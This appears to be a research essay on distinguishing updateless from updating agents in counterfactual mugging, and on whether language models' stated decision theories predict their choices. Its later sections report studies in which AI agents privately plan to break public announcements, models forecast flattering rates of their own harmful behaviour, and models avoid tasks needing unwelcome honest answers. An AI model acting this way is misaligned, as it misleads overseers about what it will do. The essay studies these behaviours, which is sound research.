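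A binding answer shows whether the agent considers the deal good in advance. An agent may decline to bind itself because it expects to meet No-mega, who rewards refusers, or because it doesn't believe the offer. The observer learns something about the agent's starting beliefs, but not whether it would still act on them after seeing the coin.

In most experiments, a difference between the strategy method and ordinary play suggests that the method has distorted people's choices. In counterfactual mugging, however, an updating agent has good reason to promise payment in advance and to refuse on tails if it has made no promise. If nearly all agents asked in advance promise to pay, but few of those who weren't asked pay on tails, the difference is evidence that many of the agents are updating.

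### Three questions for three agents

An observer can learn more by asking for a forecast that does not bind the agent. Some updating agents know that they would refuse once they saw tails, but others do not realize this, perhaps because they find the deal attractive now and assume they still will later. The table shows how these two kinds of agent and an updateless agent would respond, assuming that they answer honestly, that Omega does not hear the forecast, and that the agent deciding after tails has made no binding promise.

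| Agent | Binding choice before the toss and Omega's forecast | Non-binding forecast before the toss | Choice after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| updateless | pay | "I would pay" | pays |
| updating, aware that it will refuse | pay | "I would refuse" | refuses |
| updating, unaware that it will refuse | pay | "I would pay" | refuses |

All three agents make the same binding choice. The non-binding forecast identifies the updating agent that knows it will refuse, and the choice after tails identifies the updateless agent, so these two answers together distinguish all three. The agents resemble the resolute, sophisticated and naive people in the experiments on keeping to plans, although those experiments had no predictor.

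Suppose that 1,000 agents include 100 updateless ones, 500 updating ones that know they will refuse to pay, and 400 updating ones that will refuse but don't know it. If the observer asks for binding choices, all 1,000 commit to paying. If the observer asks for forecasts instead, 500 say they would pay. About 250 of those 500 then see tails, and only about 50 of them pay. An observer who relied on the forecasts would think that half the agents would pay on tails, when only a tenth would.

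If Omega makes no errors, the observer can tell what an agent that sees heads would have chosen on tails by whether Omega gives it the prize. One toss per agent is therefore enough to classify all 1,000.

An agent could also forecast that it would refuse and then pay, perhaps because it had no settled view and found Omega's explanation persuasive. The table leaves out habitual payers and generous people too. They would match the updateless row, so the observer would still need to vary the prize to identify them.

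Asking for a forecast can change the agent. An updating agent that has never thought about Omega may realise, when asked, that it would refuse. It then moves from the last row of the table to the middle one. Or it may forecast that it would pay and afterwards feel obliged to keep its word. If the agent is a program, the observer can avoid both problems by asking one copy for the forecast and showing tails to another. With people, the observer can do the same with separate groups, but learns only how common each answer is.

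### When Omega makes its forecast

A binding question reveals more if the observer asks it after Omega has sealed its forecast but before the coin lands. An updating agent that follows causal decision theory will then decline to promise, because it reasons that the promise can't change the forecast and would cost it $50 on average. This assumes the agent is sure that it isn't a simulation Omega is running to make the forecast.

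An updating agent that follows evidential decision theory still promises to pay, because its promise is evidence that Omega predicted the agent would pay. After seeing the coin land tails, the agent refuses to pay unless it has already committed itself to paying.

| Agent | Binding choice before the forecast | Binding choice after the forecast, before the toss | Choice after tails, with no promise |
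|---|---|---|---|
| updateless | pay | pay | pays |
| updating, evidential | pay | pay | refuses |
| updating, causal | pay | refuse | refuses |

The strategy method can therefore separate causal updating agents from updateless ones, but only if the agents believe that the forecast is already fixed. This could be hard to arrange in practice, because an agent that has long known about the deal may have bound itself to pay before Omega sealed the forecast. The observer would then see a causal agent agree to pay.

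### Insincere answers

A non-binding forecast is useful only if the agent has no reason to lie. If Omega hears the forecast and believes it, an updating agent that knows it will refuse to pay should say it would pay. It then collects $10,000 on heads and keeps its $100 on tails. The observer can remove this motive by keeping the forecast secret from Omega, but an agent with nothing at stake may not bother to think about the question.

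The observer could reward accurate forecasts, but too large a reward turns the forecast into a commitment. Suppose the observer pays $150 if the coin lands tails and the agent's choice matches its forecast. An updating agent that forecast payment would then gain $50 by paying, since it gives Omega $100 and receives $150. The agent can foresee this before the toss. If Omega knows about the reward and predicts correctly, forecasting payment is worth an average of $5,025 to the agent, while forecasting refusal is worth $75. So the agent forecasts payment, and it pays if the coin lands tails.

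With a $10 reward, the agent would refuse on tails whatever it had said, so if it knows this, it does best to forecast a refusal. The same $100 limit applies to the bonus in Siniscalchi's procedure. The prize is equally likely to be the game payoff or the bonus, so a bonus of more than $100 would lead an updating agent to keep a promise it would otherwise break.

Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, study how to pay people for honest reports without changing the choices they report on. In one of their examples, a student answers a multiple-choice question and then reports how likely the answer is to be right. If the payment for this report increases with justified confidence, the student may choose an obviously wrong option so that they can confidently report that it is wrong.

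Pęski and Stewart find that an experimenter can always ask for a person's expected payoff without creating such an incentive, but that asking for the probability that their choice was best often creates one. This suggests asking the agent how much it expects to gain from Omega's deal. An updating agent that knows it will refuse would answer $0, and the other two agents in the first table would answer $4,950. But the proof assumes that the person's choice doesn't affect the uncertain facts that determine the payoff. Omega's forecast depends on the choice, so the result doesn't guarantee that this question avoids creating the incentive.

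The observer could also sell the commitment by offering the agent, before the forecast and the toss, a $500 contract that binds it to pay Omega. An updating agent that knows it would otherwise refuse expects to gain $4,950 from being bound, so it buys the contract. An updateless agent declines because it expects to pay without one, and so does an updating agent that wrongly believes it would pay. If the coin lands tails, the observer can tell these last two apart because only the updateless agent pays.

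More generally, an agent that thinks it would pay with probability w values the contract at $4,950 × (1 − w). At a price of $500, it buys if it thinks it has more than about a 10% chance of refusing to pay. The contract still makes its buyers pay, but buying it shows that they doubted they would pay without it. An agent that doesn't believe in Omega would also decline the contract, so the observer has to check for disbelief separately.

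### Does it matter where the policy came from?

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the agent already had the policy or formed it in response to the question. Omega wants to know whether the agent will pay on tails. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker wants her $1,000, and if the agent can bind itself before she decides whether to stop, she doesn't need to know its decision theory. Someone designing an agent for one deal could also build an updating agent with a reliable way to make promises.

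But a commitment covers only the situations it specifies. Suppose an agent could face ten deals like Omega's, and the observer asks for binding answers about nine of them. An updating agent promises to pay wherever paying is profitable when judged in advance, but still refuses in the tenth deal. An updateless agent gives the same nine answers, and also pays in the tenth if that is profitable when judged in advance. The observer therefore can't tell from the answers which agent would pay in the tenth.

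The commitment also can't change forecasts made before it, so a causal updating agent has no reason to bind itself for their sake. It still gives in to a blackmailer who works from an old copy of its code. An updateless agent would refuse that blackmailer too, if refusing was the best policy by its original beliefs.

A promise also binds an updating agent only as far as it is enforced. The $1,000 forfeit in Nesov's contract is enough to make such an agent hand over $100. If Omega asks for $2,000 and offers a proportionally larger prize, the agent will break the contract and lose $1,000 instead of $2,000. An observer who had seen it pay the $100 as promised might expect it to pay the $2,000 too, since the deal is just as good in advance.

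## Do language models' stated views on decision theory reveal their policies?

An observer could ask an agent which decision theory it accepts, instead of asking about one deal at a time, and infer from the answer what it would do in situations nobody has described to it. Language models are easy to question this way, so researchers have collected many of their answers.

### What DTBench measures

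Many of these answers come from DTBench, a benchmark created by a team at Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, which publishes models' scores on it, DTBench has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box, and have no correct answers.

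Kundu and colleagues reproduce a capability question about Alice, who is on her way to a transparent Newcomb problem and could buy a sleep mask. The mask can be worth paying for if she would take both boxes on seeing the million but only one if she couldn't see inside. A model can work this out regardless of what it would do in Alice's place. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, where random guessing would score 40%. A model that good at the subject could describe an updateless agent convincingly without being one.

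For each attitude question, DTBench records whether the answer agrees with evidential decision theory only, causal decision theory only, both or neither. An updateless agent has no category of its own, and its answers would fall in several:

| Problem | Updating, causal | Updating, evidential | Updateless | Category of the updateless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box | evidential only |
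| termite letter | refuse | pay | refuse | causal only |
| counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuse | refuse | pay | neither |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | refuse | refuse | pay | neither |

Most of the attitude questions are like the first row. One of DTBench's makers explains in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post about an Anthropic model, that evidential and functional decision theory almost always agree on these questions. Only a few, including the last three in the table, separate updating evidential agents from updateless ones. If there were six such questions, an updateless agent that agreed with evidential decision theory on all the others would score 124 out of 130, or 95%, the same as an updating evidential agent that misread six questions. DTBench's makers tentatively plan to add more questions of this kind and measure updatelessness separately.

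In DTBench, Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer on 17 questions. On 13 of them, updating and updateless theories give the same answer, so the model departed from both. The theories differ on only two. Of the remaining two, one was unclear and one mentioned evidential decision theory by name. This count leaves out some questions that mix decision theory with other things. In one of these, an AI assistant notices that a user's program will learn to act like a causal decision theorist, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. DTBench counts that as a causal answer, but it may only reflect a view about when assistants should speak up.

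### Every model takes one box

In two informal surveys, every language model asked about Newcomb's problem chose one box. For *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, published in June 2025, a blogger turned off web search and asked nine models, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" The post gives one answer from each model, and Mistral Small chose only after the blogger insisted. In early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* put Newcomb's problem and the Sleeping Beauty problem to seven newer models, asking for their "personal answers" and their confidence in each. All seven were one-boxers and thirders.

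The samples are tiny. The second survey describes itself as an exploration and suggests that the word "personal" influenced the answers. It also used two of the models through an account that may have stored preferences, though anonymous attempts gave about the same results. Wording can matter. One forum user reported that Claude Fable took both boxes under a default prompt, but one box when the prompt also told it to ignore what philosophers think.

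The models may also be repeating what they read in training. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among decision theorists, 73% favoured two and 20% favoured one. On LessWrong in 2013, 63% favoured one box and 7% favoured two. The models' answers are much closer to the forum's, and two of the nine quoted in 2025 call the predictor Omega, as LessWrong users often do. None of the nine mentioned functional decision theory, though, which is surprising if they were simply repeating LessWrong.

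Changing the numbers is a better test of whether a model is reasoning or reciting. The second survey asked the models whether they would still take one box if it could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a 99% reliable predictor, taking one box is then worth $990.99 on average and taking both is worth $1,010.01. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok worked out nearly the same figures but stayed with one box, which the survey interprets as a sign that Grok was reasoning from principle. That seems too generous, because causal, evidential and functional decision theory all recommend taking both boxes at 99% reliability, so Grok's answer follows none of them. Claude also stayed with one box, but it assumed the prediction would be right, in which case taking one box pays $1 more.

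The same survey included the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Six models said they would smoke, and Qwen declined to answer. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion that an expert could recognise functional decision theory by this combination of answers, which matches evidential decision theory on Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory on smoking. DTBench's makers reply that many evidential decision theorists would smoke too.

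Whoever is right about that, the combination is no evidence of whether a model is updateless. Before choosing in Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing that bears on what is in the closed box, so an updating agent and an updateless agent choose with the same beliefs. To tell the two apart, the surveys would have had to show the models a full box, or a coin that had already landed tails.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against its copies

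In August 2026, researchers reported an experiment on whether training a model to act a certain way also changes the decision theory it endorses. They had Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gains 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 2 points and the other loses 1. In some versions, the lone defector gains 10 points instead.

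For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses and graded each one by its average score against the other 15. Training then made responses with above-average grades more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose that 12 of the 16 cooperate and four defect:

- A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and four defectors, and averages (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47 points.
- A defector meets 12 cooperators and three defectors, and averages 24/15 = 1.6 points.

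The group average is 0.75, so training favours the defectors. With these payoffs, a defector's grade is 17/15 of a point higher than a cooperator's, whatever the mix. The pressure stops only when all 16 responses are alike. If they all cooperate, each scores 1 and training has nothing to reinforce, but a single defection is enough to start moving the group towards universal defection, where every response scores 0. The grading rule never compares a group of cooperators with a group of defectors, which is the comparison an updateless agent would make.

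In this small run, the researchers adjusted a limited set of added weights over 70 steps, using 32 prompts and 16 responses per prompt at each step, or about 36,000 responses in total. The prompts described situations such as two stallholders setting prices or two boats sharing a lake. They avoided terms such as "defect" and "decision theory", but Kimi still reliably identified the game.

After the training, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct, and it named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench, 24 attitude answers moved from evidential-only to causal-only and two moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the evidential-only answers. Only three of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor and eight involved several parties, so the change had spread well beyond the game Kimi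 trained on. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in all 100 of its samples, although Fable often added that it preferred LessWrong-style theories more generally.

After training, Kimi judged cooperating with a copy differently depending on whether the question mentioned LessWrong. Before training, it never agreed that such cooperation is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it tended to persuade itself that the forum was right to call cooperation rational.

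The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They simplified the environment and chose settings that made the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train commercial models on games this close to the textbook case, and they expect the pressure in more general settings to be weaker and noisier. They don't know how large the effect would be there, or how easily other training could override it.

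Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model's stated theory can be related to how it acts, because the training rewarded choices in a game and the stated theory changed along with them. But the change was between evidential and causal decision theory, and cooperating with a copy that really acts is not evidence of updatelessness.

The researchers also consider a model that first picks the policy it would want all its copies to follow. With the payoffs above, it would always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. But if a lone defector gained 4 points instead of 2, the best shared policy would be to cooperate with probability 75%, which is worth 1.125 points on average. The other 25% of responses would be defections with above-average grades, so training would push the model away from its policy. Whether such a model keeps its policy therefore depends on the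 payoffs in its training.

### Endorsing, recommending and acting

Fable 5 endorses a theory when it names functional decision theory, and gives advice when it tells a user to take one box. If it controlled an account and had to decide whether to hand over $100, it would be acting itself. The theory it endorses, the advice it gives and the way it acts can all differ. A model might endorse the theory it has seen the best arguments for, and advise a stranger to pay Omega because it loses nothing by giving that advice, but refuse to spend a client's money on a prize the client can no longer win.

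There is evidence that models don't always act on what they say, even in simpler cases. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked models how likely various future events were, then had them bet on those events at market odds. No model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability more than 79% of the time in any test, although most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin. The models are old by now (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among them), but the result casts doubt on whether we can learn an agent's starting beliefs by asking for them.

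*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the most careful study of whether models can forecast their own behaviour. It measured 12 models on nine tests. One test recorded how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it, with a separate rate for each academic subject. Blandfort and Pawar then asked the model to predict its rates, and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 would mean no relation.

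| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| its forecast about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| its forecast about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| its forecast about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| other models' forecasts about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

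The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Larger models did not do detectably better. The word "you" did change the rates that models predicted. On tests of harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

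None of the nine tests involved a predictor or a lost coin toss. A model could also forecast a single yes-or-no choice well even if it is poor at forecasting how its behaviour varies between subjects. The flattering bias is still a worry, because paying Omega can sound principled, and a model might say it would pay just as it says it would not give in to a pushy user.

Some results are more favourable to self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models trained to predict those same responses. But it also cites Laine and colleagues, who gave models situations in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked which one they would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance. Asking a model whether it would choose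 as an updating or an updateless agent poses much the same kind of question.

Models also say different things to different audiences. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement, and then acted. In groups that used a single model, the share of actions that contradicted the announcement ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it had announced in one game but contradicted its announcements 62% of the time in another. Where agents contradicted their announcements most often, over 90% of the contradictions followed a private plan that already differed from the announcement. The exception was GPT-5.2 in a game about who will volunteer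 to accept a lower payoff, where only 4.5% of the contradictions were planned.

In the games where agents broke the most announcements, an observer would have learned more from the private plans than from the announcements. But each agent acted soon after writing its plan, and may have followed it for that reason.

### Forecasting the choice after tails

To test for updatelessness, a tester can compare a model's prediction of its choice after tails with the choices it makes in separate runs, where it has no earlier prediction to match. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) has prompts for a similar comparison on ethical dilemmas. They ask a model to predict the conclusion it would reach by reasoning step by step, then have it do the reasoning in a separate prompt. The same wording would suit Omega's deal, because a model that refuses immediately might pay after reasoning, or the reverse.

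Suppose a model forecasts payment in 90 of 100 runs but pays in only 30 of another 100. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 14 points, so the model probably updates on the coin's result and fails to predict that it will. If the model instead pays as often as it forecast, the tester still has to vary the prize to rule out that it pays from generosity.

The tester could also use Blandfort and Pawar's controls, asking the model what a capable AI agent would do after tails and asking other models what they would do themselves. If those answers predicted the model's payments as well as its own forecasts did, the tester would learn little about that model in particular from its forecasts.

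The test also needs to give the model something to lose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes 20 models perform the tasks they choose, and finds, for instance, that models strongly avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A tester could use tasks instead of dollars. On tails, Omega would ask the model to take on a task it usually avoids. On heads, Omega would give the model tasks it usually chooses, but only if the model would have accepted the unwelcome task on tails. The model's choice would then determine what it had to do next, though this would not prove that it cares about the outcome.

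Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be good models to start with, because they named the same decision theory 100 times out of 100, and their answers imply a prediction. If they follow that theory and believe the offer, they should pay $100 after tails when the forgone prize was $10,000 and refuse when it was $50.
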